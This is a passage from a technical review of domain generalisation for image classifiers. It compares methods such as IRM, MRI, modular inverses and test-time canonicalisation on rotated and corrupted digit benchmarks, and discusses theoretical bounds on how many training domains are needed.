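| Method | Version a | Version b |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 1.44 | 0.73 |
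| IRM, simple penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRM, better optimiser | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI, better optimiser | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Oracle | 0.58 | 0.24 |

MRI comes much closer to the oracle, a reference model that avoids the misleading colours. The value 0.69 is $\log 2$, the loss of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half for every image. With the simple penalty, IRM had the same loss in training, so it had probably satisfied its constraint by learning nothing. MRI fixes that problem, but a model that undoes each domain's transformation also satisfies MRI's condition, because if predictions depend only on the base image, their average for each label is the same in every training domain.

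### When training domains vary enough

Defenders of these losses can blame the failures on poor training data, because a penalty on differences between domains has little effect when the domains are similar. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) reports that HSIC alone gave a weak training signal on Colored MNIST, whose two training domains differ little in how often colour matches the label. Adding a second penalty that compares the two domains directly improved the signal, but giving it too much weight ruined performance in all domains.

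For linear features, the reply has a proof behind it. Suppose each domain adds its own shift $v_e$ to the input, and the features are $\phi(x)=Ax$ for some matrix $A$. If the average features of each class agree in two training domains, then

$$A(v_e-v_{e'})=0.$$

With enough training domains, the differences $v_e-v_{e'}$ span every direction in which a shift can occur. The matrix then removes all of those directions, so it also removes a new shift. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for random shifts, in which the number of training domains must grow at least in proportion to the number of directions. In their simulation with reversing numbers, which had 11 training domains, the methods that used only training domains, IRM and alignment within each class, beat ERM on the same data by 4.9 and 6.5 percentage points respectively.

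Rewarding invariance among the training domains helps only if something in the input is invariant. In another of their simulations, every input number shifted between domains, and shifted much more in the target domain than in training. IRM and alignment within each class scored about 56%, no better than ERM. Alignment with unlabelled target data reached 87.6%, close to the 89.0% of a model trained on labelled target data.

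The linear proof works because a matrix cannot treat a familiar shift differently from an unfamiliar one in the same direction, but a neural network can. With five training angles, a network may store a separate inverse for each, and matching the features at those angles does not constrain the features at a sixth. Adding domains makes this table of inverses larger and harder to learn, but it can still achieve the same loss as a general rule.

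Network size may matter for the same reason. Galstyan and colleagues trained one architecture at different widths on the coloured digits, using HSIC at the weight that had worked best. The wider networks fitted the training domains better, but their features were less invariant when the measurement included the unseen domain.

HSIC can also help when there are no domains to align. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) describes a loss that measures the dependence between a model's errors and its input. Networks trained with this loss on upright digits alone were more accurate than ordinary networks on digits randomly rotated by up to 45 degrees in either direction. Those networks had no training rotations to store, so the loss must have improved accuracy through some other effect on what they learned.

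## What happens when the transformation is new, and do more training domains help?

If a network always applied the nearest stored inverse, it would do about equally well at every hidden angle of the rotated-digit benchmark. The full results by angle show how far real networks depart from that:

| Hidden angle | Raw pixels (2015) | Multi-task autoencoder with noise (2015) | Ilse and colleagues' method (2019) | ERM in DomainBed (2020) |
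|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 52.4% | 82.5% | 93.5% | 95.6% |
| 15° | 74.1% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 30° | 71.4% | 93.4% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 45° | 61.4% | 78.6% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 60° | 67.4% | 94.2% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 75° | 55.4% | 80.5% | 93.0% | 96.7% |

Ghifary and colleagues measured the first two columns, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the last two. ERM makes roughly three to four times as many errors at the two end angles as at the middle ones. The 2019 method is slightly more accurate than ERM at every middle angle but much less accurate at both ends, so its lower average (97.2% against 98.0%) comes entirely from the ends.

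Four of the six tests in this benchmark use angles between two training angles (interpolation), and the other two use angles one step outside the training range (extrapolation). The performance gap between the two groups is consistent with networks blending the inverses of neighbouring angles, but does not prove that they do.

A second comparison counts against the nearest-inverse rule. *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (2023) reports an ordinary network's accuracy on rotated digits as 96.8% at 0 degrees, 94.2% at 10, 87.2% at 20, 71.6% at 30, 25.2% at 60 and 12.8% at 90, as one would expect from a network that knows only upright digits. A classifier with the same tolerance would read roughly nine in ten digits correctly if they were 15 degrees off. ERM beats that at all six hidden angles. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but real networks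 probably do something better than applying the nearest inverse and reading the result with an upright-digit classifier.

The 2015 results fit the interpolation account at five angles but contradict it at 45 degrees, where the autoencoder did worse than at either end of the range even though it had trained at 30 and 60. All seven methods that Ghifary and colleagues compared did worse at 45 degrees than at 15, 30 or 60. One of them was a classifier on raw pixels, with no learned features, so the dip can't be caused by how autoencoders represent rotation. An unlucky draw of hard digits can't explain it either, because the same 1,000 digits appear at every angle. The most likely cause is something in the 45-degree images, perhaps the way the software rotated pictures only 16 pixels wide. The dip doesn't appear with DomainBed's larger images.

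The companion benchmark with rescaled digits shows the same contrast between holding out a size in the middle of the range and holding out one at the end. The autoencoder with noise scored 98.0% on held-out digits at 0.9 of their original size, when training included both smaller and larger digits. It scored 76.0% on held-out full-size digits, which were larger than any in training.

### Angles far outside the training range

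A held-out angle 15 degrees from the nearest training angle is an easy test. Angles far outside the training range, such as 180 degrees, are more informative because a model that had only stored a few inverse rotations would fail there, while a model that had learned rotation invariance would not.

However, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and a 9 looks like a 6. These two digits make up about a fifth of MNIST, so a network that recognizes shapes perfectly could score as low as 80% at that angle. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving out one of the two digits or by using a task that puts both in the same class, such as separating 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

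Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, left out the 9s. They drew the other digits in blue on random black-and-white checkerboards and rotated them in steps of 36 degrees, which gives ten angles. Training covered the five from −72 to 72 degrees. They compared a small plain network with one that reverses the rotation in its features. Averaged over left and right turns, the accuracies were:

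| Angle | In training? | Plain network | Reverses an inferred rotation | Reverses the true rotation |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | yes | 77.3% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| 36° | yes | 78.7% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| 72° | yes | 74.8% | 86.7% | 95.7% |
| 108° | no | 31.2% | 85.9% | 95.7% |
| 144° | no | 25.7% | 86.0% | 95.7% |
| 180° | no | 25.6% | 86.6% | 95.8% |

Random guessing among nine classes gives about 11% accuracy. The plain network's accuracy falls by more than half one step outside the training range. Testing at a held-out 45 degrees could not have detected this drop.

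The other network also works by undoing the rotation, but it does not collapse. Its encoder represents an image as 70 numbers, and a matrix $M$ represents a rotation of 36 degrees. If an image has been rotated by $k$ steps, multiplying its features by $M^{-k}$ should give the features of the upright digit. Training supplies $k$ for every image and penalizes differences between the restored features of two rotated copies of the same digit. At test time, the network tries all ten reversals and picks the one whose result is closest to a stored set of upright examples. In repeated runs with 2,000 stored examples, it picked the right angle only 71.5% of the time but the right class 87.0% of the time, so it often classified the digit correctly even when it chose the wrong angle.

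Undoing carries over to new angles here because the network applies a rule instead of storing a separate inverse for each angle. It trained with up to two steps in either direction, and 180 degrees is five repetitions of the same step. The researchers supplied part of this rule, since their matrix returns to its starting point after ten steps. In a second version, the network learned the matrix, with a penalty that encourages it to return to its starting point after 70 repetitions. Ten divides 70, so the penalty allows the correct ten-step cycle without specifying it. This version scored between 85.4% and 89.3% across the ten angles.

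A learned rule can still lose accuracy outside its training range. After training on horizontal shifts of up to 4 pixels, the learned version scored 94.2% at a shift of 2 pixels and 71.7% at 14. Dinh and Deny note that there is no theory for predicting how far outside the training range such a matrix stays accurate. Their results also imply that a good score on a test at 180 degrees rules out a short table of inverses but doesn't show that the network is invariant, since a network that undoes rotations by a general rule would pass just as easily.

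*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) provides evidence on how dense the training angles must be. It tests image generators that take an angle as input and must produce a picture with that rotation. Training leaves out a range of angles around 0 degrees, and an output counts as correct if it is within 5 degrees of the requested angle. Ten copies of the main model, which differed only in their random seed, averaged 68.0% accuracy on angles up to 45 degrees outside the training range. The worst copy scored 32.3% and the best 100%.

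Most of the failures were within about 15 degrees of the centre of the gap, so training on angles on both sides is not enough if those angles are too far away. A model trained at every whole degree from 30 to 329 scored 100% on the missing angles, while the ten copies averaged 79.7% at the same distances from their own range. All the models in the comparison of training grids scored 100% on their training angles, so those scores didn't predict which models would fail. This task requires drawing a rotation rather than ignoring one, but it shows how much solutions with equal training scores can differ outside the training range.

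### New objects or new transformations

So far the objects have stayed the same and the angle has changed. Two other kinds of transfer are easy to confuse, a known transformation on new objects and a new transformation on known objects. In experiments, the first often works and the second mostly does not. For example, a network that has learned to ignore rotation in pictures of buses might also ignore it in pictures of chairs, but a network trained on rotated digits probably would not cope with digits whose brightness has changed.

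Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, used untextured 3D models of everyday objects. They took 250 objects from each of ten classes, such as bottles, buses and clocks, and trained a separate network for each of six transformations. The amount of the transformation varied at random from image to image. One type of network received two pictures and had to decide whether they showed the same object. Its accuracy on classes absent from training, where guessing gives 50%, was:

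| Test | Translation | Rotation | Scale | Brightness | Contrast | Viewpoint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New classes of 3D models | 95.0% | 96.6% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| Photographs of real objects | 93.3% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| New classes, network trained without the transformation | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 52.2% | 50.9% |

They also tested seven standard image classifiers. Each trial used a classifier's features to match a transformed object to another view of the same object among five candidates. Accuracy was about 90% for every transformation except viewpoint, where it was about 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. Five objects per class, or 50 in all, were enough to reach this level, and adding more made no visible difference.

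Biscione and Bowers then tested each network on transformations that it had not trained on. Networks trained on translation, rotation, scale or viewpoint did about as well on the other transformations as networks trained on no transformations. The one exception was that brightness training helped with contrast and contrast training helped with brightness, probably because both operations rescale pixel values and leave every edge in place. These tests also used new classes, but the networks handled new classes well under a familiar transformation, so the new transformation must have caused most of the loss.

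Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, measured the same two kinds of transfer across 18 transformations, including rotation, inversion and blur. In their images, each class is a single photograph of an object, which the computer transforms and pastes onto a random nature scene. They train one network per transformation and measure how much its features $\phi$ change when only the transformation changes:

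$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|}{\mathbb E\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ show the same object on the same background under two random settings of the transformation, while $x$ and $x'$ are any two images. A value of 0 means complete invariance, and a value of 1 means that changing the transformation alters the features as much as replacing the whole image.

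Speicher and colleagues trained a second group of networks on random patterns to find out whether a network needs natural objects to learn an invariance. Each class was one pattern of random pixels on a random background, transformed in the same way as the photographs.

| Training images | Tested on | Training objects | New objects of the same kind | The other kind of image | CIFAR-10 photographs |
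|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs | the training transformation | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Photographs | other transformations | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Photographs, untransformed | all transformations | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Random patterns | the training transformation | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Random patterns | other transformations | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
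| Random patterns, untransformed | all transformations | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The photograph-trained networks were almost as invariant on new objects (0.15) as on the training objects (0.14). However, training on one transformation did not reduce sensitivity to the others, which was 0.40, compared with 0.39 for networks trained without any transformation. This matches what Biscione and Bowers found, but for a much longer list of operations.

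Training on random patterns reduced the networks' sensitivity to the training transformation on photographs of objects, to 0.24 from 0.35 without that training. On CIFAR-10, these networks were about as invariant as the photograph-trained ones, and the difference between the two groups was far smaller than the spread between networks (around 0.2). So a network can learn part of an invariance without seeing a natural object. The invariance was incomplete, since sensitivity rose from 0.12 on the training patterns to 0.44 on new ones.

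In another experiment, Speicher and colleagues built eight nested sets of transformations, each with one more than the last. They trained a network on each set, froze its features, and tested it on tasks that used each of the eight sets. Networks trained on all the transformations in a task reached almost 100% accuracy, even if they had also trained on others. Accuracy fell with each transformation that was missing from training.

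Transfer to new objects also has limits. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) studies datasets in which a few classes have most of the images, and Speicher and colleagues cite it as evidence that networks can struggle to generalise some invariances.

Both sets of experiments used random transformations, so the networks trained on a wide range of rotations instead of five fixed ones. Their successes may not carry over to benchmarks with one transformation per domain. Five rotations are unlikely to prepare a network for a change of scale if thousands do not, so the failures are more likely to carry over.

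### Domains as samples

Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test images are random draws from one distribution, and describes how many images a learner needs. The theory of domain generalisation assumes that domains are also random draws, from a distribution over domains, and that images are then drawn from each domain. A benchmark with five training angles and 9,000 images at each therefore has 45,000 images but a sample of only five domains.

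Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound for this setting. Let $n$ be the number of training domains and $m$ the number of images in each. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every classifier $f$ of the chosen type satisfies

$$L_{\text{new}}(f)\le L_{\text{train}}(f)+2\mathcal R_{mn}+2\mathcal R_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

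$L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on a newly drawn domain. The terms $\mathcal R_{mn}$ and $\mathcal R_n$ measure how easily classifiers of this type can fit random noise, given $mn$ images or $n$ domains. For typical types of classifier, ERM approaches the best possible classifier of its type at a rate of

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Adding more images per domain shrinks only the first part. Once each domain has plenty of images, only adding new domains helps, and halving the second part takes four times as many domains.

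The bound guarantees nothing for Rotated MNIST. With $n=5$, $m=9{,}333$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term for images is about 0.02, but the one for domains is about 1.8, which alone exceeds the maximum loss of 1. Reducing the domain term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains. Networks do much better on the actual benchmark than the bound guarantees, because the bound has to cover any collection of domains, including ones with nothing like the smooth progression from 15 to 30 to 45 degrees.

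Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, get closer to the problem of stored inverses. They require the error to stay below a threshold $\tau$ in nearly every new domain. This is stricter than requiring a low average error, because an average of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors in the rest. They assume that some classifier of the chosen type achieves an error of $\tau-\alpha$ in all domains.

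The number of training domains needed then depends on how freely the classifiers can succeed in some domains and fail in others. Dwork and colleagues call a set of domains shattered if, for every subset, some classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in each domain of the subset and above $\tau$ in every other domain. The size of the largest shattered set, which they call the domain shattering dimension, determines the number of domains needed up to logarithmic factors. They prove that this dimension is at most on the order of $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of classifier is.

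If a network can store the inverses of 50 digit rotations, it can shatter a set of 50 well-separated angles. This means that for any subset of those angles, some setting of the weights undoes exactly the rotations in that subset and fails at the others. The more inverses a network can store, the more training angles it needs before the theory can guarantee success at a new one. A network whose design forces one rule on all angles needs far fewer. The guarantee concerns the worst case, though, and ordinary training may produce the general rule long before there are more training angles than the network can store inverses for.

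Both results assume that the new domain comes from the same distribution as the training domains, so neither applies to 180 degrees when the training angles lie between 0 and 75. Even a million training angles within that range would give no guarantee outside it. The benchmark's angles are also evenly spaced rather than randomly sampled, and when the smallest or largest angle is held out, it lies outside the range of the others.

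If the total number of images, $mn$, is fixed, the bound by Li and colleagues favours spreading them over as many domains as possible. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that there is a limit to this. The derived requirement has the form

$$m\ge \frac{a}{n}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the desired error and the type of classifier. Each domain would then need at least $b$ images however many domains there are.

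The proof does not establish that a domain with too few images teaches little, though the claim is plausible. One step assumes that a single classifier fitted to all the domains has an average training loss no higher than separate classifiers fitted to each. Normally, the single classifier's loss is at least as high. If two equally large domains give opposite labels to the same images, separate classifiers make no errors, while any single classifier gets half the answers wrong. The step does hold if one classifier is perfect in every domain. Even then, $b$ comes from an upper bound on the error, so it describes how many images are enough for the guarantee, not how many a network needs.

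### More domains with the same amount of data

Experiments that add domains usually add images too. This was one difficulty with the spiral dataset, which an ordinary network solved only with 1,024 domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* avoids this problem in its June 2026 experiments on Rotated-Colored MNIST by keeping the total number of training images fixed as the number of domains grows from 3 to 17, so each domain gets fewer images.

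The rotations go up in steps of 45 degrees. Each rotation has ten colour settings, in which the colour disagrees with the label with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The test domain has upright digits whose colour disagrees with the label half the time, so colour doesn't help predict the label. As in Colored MNIST, label noise limits a network that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy.

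The researchers compared CORAL, which matches features across all domains, with their own method, MESSI. MESSI has six sub-networks and a router that weights each one's contribution for a given image. For each sub-network, MESSI matches features only across the domains that the sub-network mainly serves.

| Training domains | CORAL, weak penalty (1) | CORAL, strong penalty (500) | MESSI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
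| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| 11 | 70.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |
| 13 | 71.0% | 66.2% | 74.1% |
| 15 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 75.0% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% | 73.5% |

Adding training domains raised scores a great deal at first, then lowered them slightly. With three domains, all the methods scored near chance, and most of their scores agreed to two decimal places. This suggests the networks were following the same simple rule, most likely one based on colour.

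The sudden improvement between five and seven domains may have more to do with which domains were added than with how many. Suppose they were added in grid order, starting with all the colour settings for upright digits. Colour would then match the label in 90% of the images from the first three domains and 80% from the first five, making it a better guide to the label than shape, which matches in 75%. With seven domains colour would match in only 67% of the images, and with nine in 56%, so shape would become the better guide at the point where accuracy jumps. The researchers describe drawing the domains at random, so this ordering is a guess. But the calculation shows that adding a few domains with reversed colours can weaken the colour shortcut more than adding many with similar colours.

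The same ordering would explain some of the later decline. The first nine domains would use up the upright digits, so every further domain would replace upright images with rotated ones. At 17 domains, only about half of the training images would have the test domain's angle. In any case, the test angle can occur in training with other colour settings, so the experiment mainly tests whether a network ignores colour, and much less whether it handles a new rotation.

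The researchers explain the decline differently. They prove that when a penalty requires features to match across more domains, the best achievable balance between invariance and information about the label cannot improve. CORAL did decline more with the strong penalty, losing 7.9 percentage points between its best score and its score at 17 domains, compared with 2.6 with the weak penalty. MESSI lost 1.9.

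However, the theorem does not imply any loss here. The relation between shape and label is the same in every domain, so features that encode only shape satisfy the penalty for 17 domains as well as for three, and they keep all the information useful in the test domain. If accuracy falls, training must have failed to find those features. The penalty may have made them harder to find, or there may have been too few images at each setting. Training a plain ERM network on the same domains would help separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

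The researchers also tested MESSI on photographs from wildlife cameras, treating each camera location as a domain. Even with 243 training locations, it did worse on new cameras than on familiar ones. On a score that weights all animal species equally, it reached 51.1 out of 100 on new images from familiar cameras and 33.2 on images from new cameras. The mix of species also differs between locations, so the scenery may not account for the whole gap.

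## When is undoing the transformation the right solution?

Dinh and Deny's network recognises upside-down digits by undoing the rotation, and its rule works well beyond the training angles. Undoing a transformation can therefore reflect real knowledge of how images change. A system that can turn any picture back by 30 degrees can do so for a digit, a letter or a face, without relearning each one at the new angle.

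People may also undo transformations when they recognise objects. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* is inspired by research on mental rotation, which dates back to Shepard and Metzler's 1971 experiments. According to the paper, people recognise familiar objects from many viewpoints but mentally turn unfamiliar ones to a typical view first. If so, human vision uses both invariance and undoing, and a reader may mentally turn a steeply tilted letter upright before naming it.

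### Learning inverses without labels or pairs

The multi-task autoencoder of Ghifary and colleagues learned to convert digits from one angle to another by training on matched views of the same digit. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) showed in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* that networks can learn inverses with much less supervision. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and transformed each image in one half by one of ten operations: a shift of 4 pixels in one of eight directions, an inversion of brightness, or the addition of random noise. The shifts and the inversion are fixed transformations, while the noise is new for each image. Training used no labels for the digits or the operations, and because the two halves contain different images, no transformed digit was paired with its original.

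The system has ten small convolutional networks, called experts, each of which turns one image into another. An eleventh network, the discriminator, scores how much an image looks like an untouched digit. Each round of training has four steps:

1. All ten experts process the same 32 transformed digits.
2. The discriminator scores the ten outputs for each digit.
3. The expert with the highest score wins that digit. Training adjusts only the winner, to raise its score further.
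4. The discriminator trains to tell untouched digits from the outputs of all ten experts, so fooling it gets harder as the experts improve.

If $E_j$ is the $j$-th expert and $c$ is the discriminator's score, the experts' training maximises

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_j\,c\big(E_j(x)\big)\Big]$$

over the transformed images $x$. An expert that happens to be slightly better at moving digits to the left wins most of the digits that need this. It then trains on them and gets better still, while other experts win other kinds of image.

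In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to invert exactly one transformation. In the other three, one expert inverted two transformations and another inverted none, so every transformation still had an expert that inverted it.

A standard classifier trained on untouched digits got 40% of the transformed test digits right. After the winning experts restored the images, its accuracy came close to the 99% it reaches on untouched digits. This took about 600 rounds, or roughly a third of one pass through the data. With only 64 untouched digits instead of 30,000, accuracy still reached 96%.

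The classifier's score is an important check on whether the experts preserved each digit's class, because the discriminator isn't given the digit an expert was supposed to restore. An expert could fool it by turning every shifted 3 into a perfect 8, much as Schneider's Cycle-GAN changed the class of some digits when it changed their angle. If the experts had often changed the class, the classifier could not have scored close to 99%.

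Parascandolo and colleagues first trained each expert to reproduce its input unchanged. Without this step, only one run in ten gave arguably good results, because the other experts struggled to catch up with one that won many kinds of image early on. They also tried replacing the ten experts with a single network, in three sizes. All three networks learned to invert only the brightness, even though the largest had about twice as many parameters as the ten experts combined.

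Similar transformations are also hard to separate. In *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks*, Mashhadi and Nowaczyk (2023) found that the original method confuses less pronounced transformations. They added a layer that forces the experts' internal features to be orthogonal, which keeps the experts from doing the same thing. If an expert has won no images, their method also gives it some of the least convincing images from an expert that seems to be covering several transformations. With both changes, the experts on MNIST were all on course to specialise after 40 rounds, whereas the original method still confused some transformations after more than 100.

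### Why the inverses work on unfamiliar characters

Parascandolo and colleagues then applied the experts, which had trained only on digits, to Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each expert still performed its usual operation. For example, the expert that moved digits to the right also moved Omniglot characters to the right, even when they needed a different correction.

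This is good evidence that the inverses are largely independent of content. If an expert had restored a shifted 3 by classifying it as a 3 and outputting a typical 3 in the right place, it would have had no typical image to output for a character it had never seen, and would probably have produced something like a digit.

The experts probably succeed partly because of their design. Each has five layers of 3-by-3 filters, so every output pixel depends on an 11-by-11 patch of the input. That patch is large enough to copy a pixel from 4 places away but too small to cover most digits, so it is difficult for an expert to learn an inverse that depends on the digit's identity.

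The Omniglot evidence is only example images, with no accuracy score. The noise expert is also a weaker case than the others. Removing noise depends on assumptions about what clean images look like, and handwritten characters have smooth strokes and plain backgrounds, as digits do. The same expert might do badly on photographs.

In a final test, the researchers added noise to a character, shifted it diagonally and inverted its brightness. They ran the result through the three matching experts in turn and recovered recognisable letters, although each expert had trained on only one transformation. The researchers chose the experts themselves, so the system did not have to identify the transformations.

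### Undoing several corruptions at once

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) studied such combinations on a much larger scale in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*. The seven training domains in their benchmark are the unchanged images and six corrupted versions of them. The corruptions are a change of contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted brightness, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. Each has a fixed strength, though the noise pattern is random.

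The 160 test domains each combine two or more of these corruptions. The order matters, since blurring a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. The test includes all 30 ordered pairs of the six corruptions. All six can be ordered in 720 ways, so Mason and colleagues sampled the longer combinations, using 40 of three corruptions and 30 each of four, five and six.

They ran the test with different networks on three datasets: handwritten characters in 47 classes (EMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), and the faces of 388 people (FaceScrub). They compared three approaches on each dataset.

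ERM trained one network on all seven domains. The second approach added a contrastive loss on matched versions of each base image. The third used a separate module for each corruption. The researchers trained a network on unchanged images, froze it, and inserted a small block of extra layers for each corruption. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector at the point where the module $m_e$ sits, the module learns to make

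$$m_e\big(\phi(T_e(u))\big)\approx\phi(u),$$

so that the rest of the network receives roughly the features of the unchanged image. To decide where a module should go, they trained a candidate between every pair of layers for five passes through the data. They kept the one with the best accuracy on validation images from the training domains. For a test image with several corruptions, they applied all the matching modules in sequence.

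All three approaches came close to the best possible accuracy on single corruptions. ERM and the contrastive loss were also well above chance on pairs and did fairly well on combinations of three, but with five or six corruptions they rarely did better than chance. The contrastive loss improved on ERM only slightly, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10. The modules had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of corruptions on faces, where the contrastive loss was marginally ahead.

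Lost information explains only part of the decline. Blur and impulse noise can't be fully reversed, but inverting an image and then rotating it by 90 degrees loses no information. Even so, neither ERM nor the contrastive loss matched the accuracy for unchanged images on any pair.

### Invariance on the training domains did not predict success

Mason and colleagues also measured how invariant the networks had become. For each neuron just before the final layer, they found the class to which it responded most strongly. They then compared its average response to that class across domains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $a_i$ be the response under the $i$-th relevant training domain and $a_{\text{comb}}$ the response under the combination. The two scores are

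$$I_{\text{train}}=1-\big(\max_i a_i-\min_i a_i\big),\qquad I_{\text{comb}}=1-\min_i|a_i-a_{\text{comb}}|.$$

In their example, a neuron is almost invariant to altered contrast and to blur separately, but not to both at once. Its response is 1.000 for unchanged images, 0.998 with altered contrast and 0.955 with blur, so $I_{\text{train}}=0.955$. With both, the response falls to 0.638. The nearest single-corruption response is 0.955, which gives $I_{\text{comb}}=0.683$.

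On the handwritten characters, invariance across the training domains had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations. It also didn't reliably correlate with invariance on the combinations, and that correlation was sometimes negative. Most of these patterns held on the other datasets, although ERM showed a positive correlation between training invariance and accuracy on CIFAR-10. Invariance on the combinations, $I_{\text{comb}}$, correlated strongly with accuracy. This is unsurprising, since a network should do well on a combination if the combination's features resemble those of images the network already classifies correctly.

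The result leaves open whether strong invariance would help, because the contrastive loss raised training invariance only a little, even with matched images, which should be the best case for such a loss. The researchers suggest that their tuning may be responsible. They chose the loss's weight by accuracy on the training domains, and high weights reduced that accuracy.

### How far the comparison favours the modules

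The modular system also used information that the other approaches did not have. Mason and colleagues state that someone has to tell it which corruptions a test image contains so that it can apply the right modules, while ERM gets only the image. The comparison shows that separate inverses can work in combination, but a system that had to identify the corruptions itself would probably do worse.

Dinh and Deny tested how much similar information helps with their rotated digits. Their network scored 95.8% when given the true angle. When it had to infer the angle, it scored 76.1% with 100 stored examples and 88.7% with 5,000. It had only ten angles to choose from, far fewer than the possible combinations of six corruptions.

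Another limitation that Mason and colleagues name is that both the modules and the contrastive loss need matched versions of the same image, which are rarely available outside artificial benchmarks. They also note that the modules' results varied much more between random seeds, mainly because the procedure placed the modules in different layers, which mattered little on single corruptions but a lot on combinations. They ran three seeds per dataset and chose one for the main results because it was the most instructive. With another seed, the modules did better on combinations of five corruptions on CIFAR-10 but substantially worse on faces.

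The order of the inverses may be part of the problem. To reverse two operations exactly, a system has to undo the later one first:

$$x=T_2(T_1(u))\quad\Longrightarrow\quad u=T_1^{-1}\big(T_2^{-1}(x)\big).$$

Modules in different layers always run from the earlier layer to the later one. Their order is the same whether an image was blurred before or after noise was added, so it can be right for at most one of these cases.

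The researchers also tried undoing each corruption in the pixels with a chain of autoencoders. The chain did relatively poorly on combinations of two or three corruptions, partly because it was sensitive to order, but it often beat all the other approaches on longer combinations.

Combined transformations are easier to undo when their order doesn't matter and no information is lost. Dinh and Deny tested this with digits shifted horizontally and vertically, where pixels that left one side of the image reappeared on the opposite side. Each axis had 14 positions, for 196 in all. Their network trained only on shifts along one axis at a time and learned a separate inverse for each axis. When given the shifts at test time, it stayed accurate on most of the combined shifts it had not trained on, while a plain network's accuracy fell quickly.

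### Building the invariance into the network

Researchers who know in advance that rotation will matter can design the network around it. *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses an autoencoder that describes an object with ten numbers and its rotation with a separate output. The decoder uses both to rebuild the image, so the ten numbers don't have to include the angle.

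They trained this network on rotated digits from 0 to 4 and tested it on 5 to 9. The test was to decide whether two images showed the same object, using only the similarity of their ten-number descriptions. Each matching pair was an image and a rotated copy, and the other pairs came from different classes. The network performed well, even when they trained it on fewer classes. It also worked when trained on digits and tested on clothing, and vice versa. A version trained on faces worked on the faces of new people.

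These results show that the invariance to rotation carried over to new objects. They are weaker evidence about recognition in general, because every matching pair contained the same picture twice. A network could pass the face test without being able to match two different photographs of one person.

A network's built-in invariance covers only the transformations its designers chose. Dinh and Deny point out that the designers must specify these transformations mathematically beforehand. This is possible for rotation in the image plane but much harder for a change from photographs to sketches.

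### Moving a test image back towards familiar data

Test-time canonicalisation leaves the classifier as it is and searches for a better version of each test image. It needs a score $E$, usually called an energy, that is low for images resembling the training data. Given a set $G$ of possible transformations, the search looks for

$$\hat T=\arg\min_{T\in G}E\big(T^{-1}(x)\big)$$

and passes $\hat T^{-1}(x)$ to the classifier. For a tilted digit, this means trying various rotations and keeping the one that makes the digit look most typical.

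If the search always finds a unique minimum, the result is invariant to every transformation in $G$, provided that $G$ also contains all their inverses and combinations. Suppose someone applies a further transformation $S$ to the image before the search. The candidate $ST$ then produces the same picture as $T$ did before:

$$(ST)^{-1}\big(S(x)\big)=T^{-1}\big(S^{-1}(S(x))\big)=T^{-1}(x).$$

The search therefore chooses from the same pictures as before.

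*Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (Kim, Kaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts from a random transformation and refines it in small steps. Random disturbances start large, which helps the search avoid poor solutions, and shrink as it proceeds. The researchers used a classifier trained on ordinary MNIST digits, on which it scored 99.35%. They tested it on affine transformations, which include rotation, stretching and slanting, and on changes of perspective.

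| Method | Affine transformations | Changes of perspective |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier alone | 55.5% | 88.0% |
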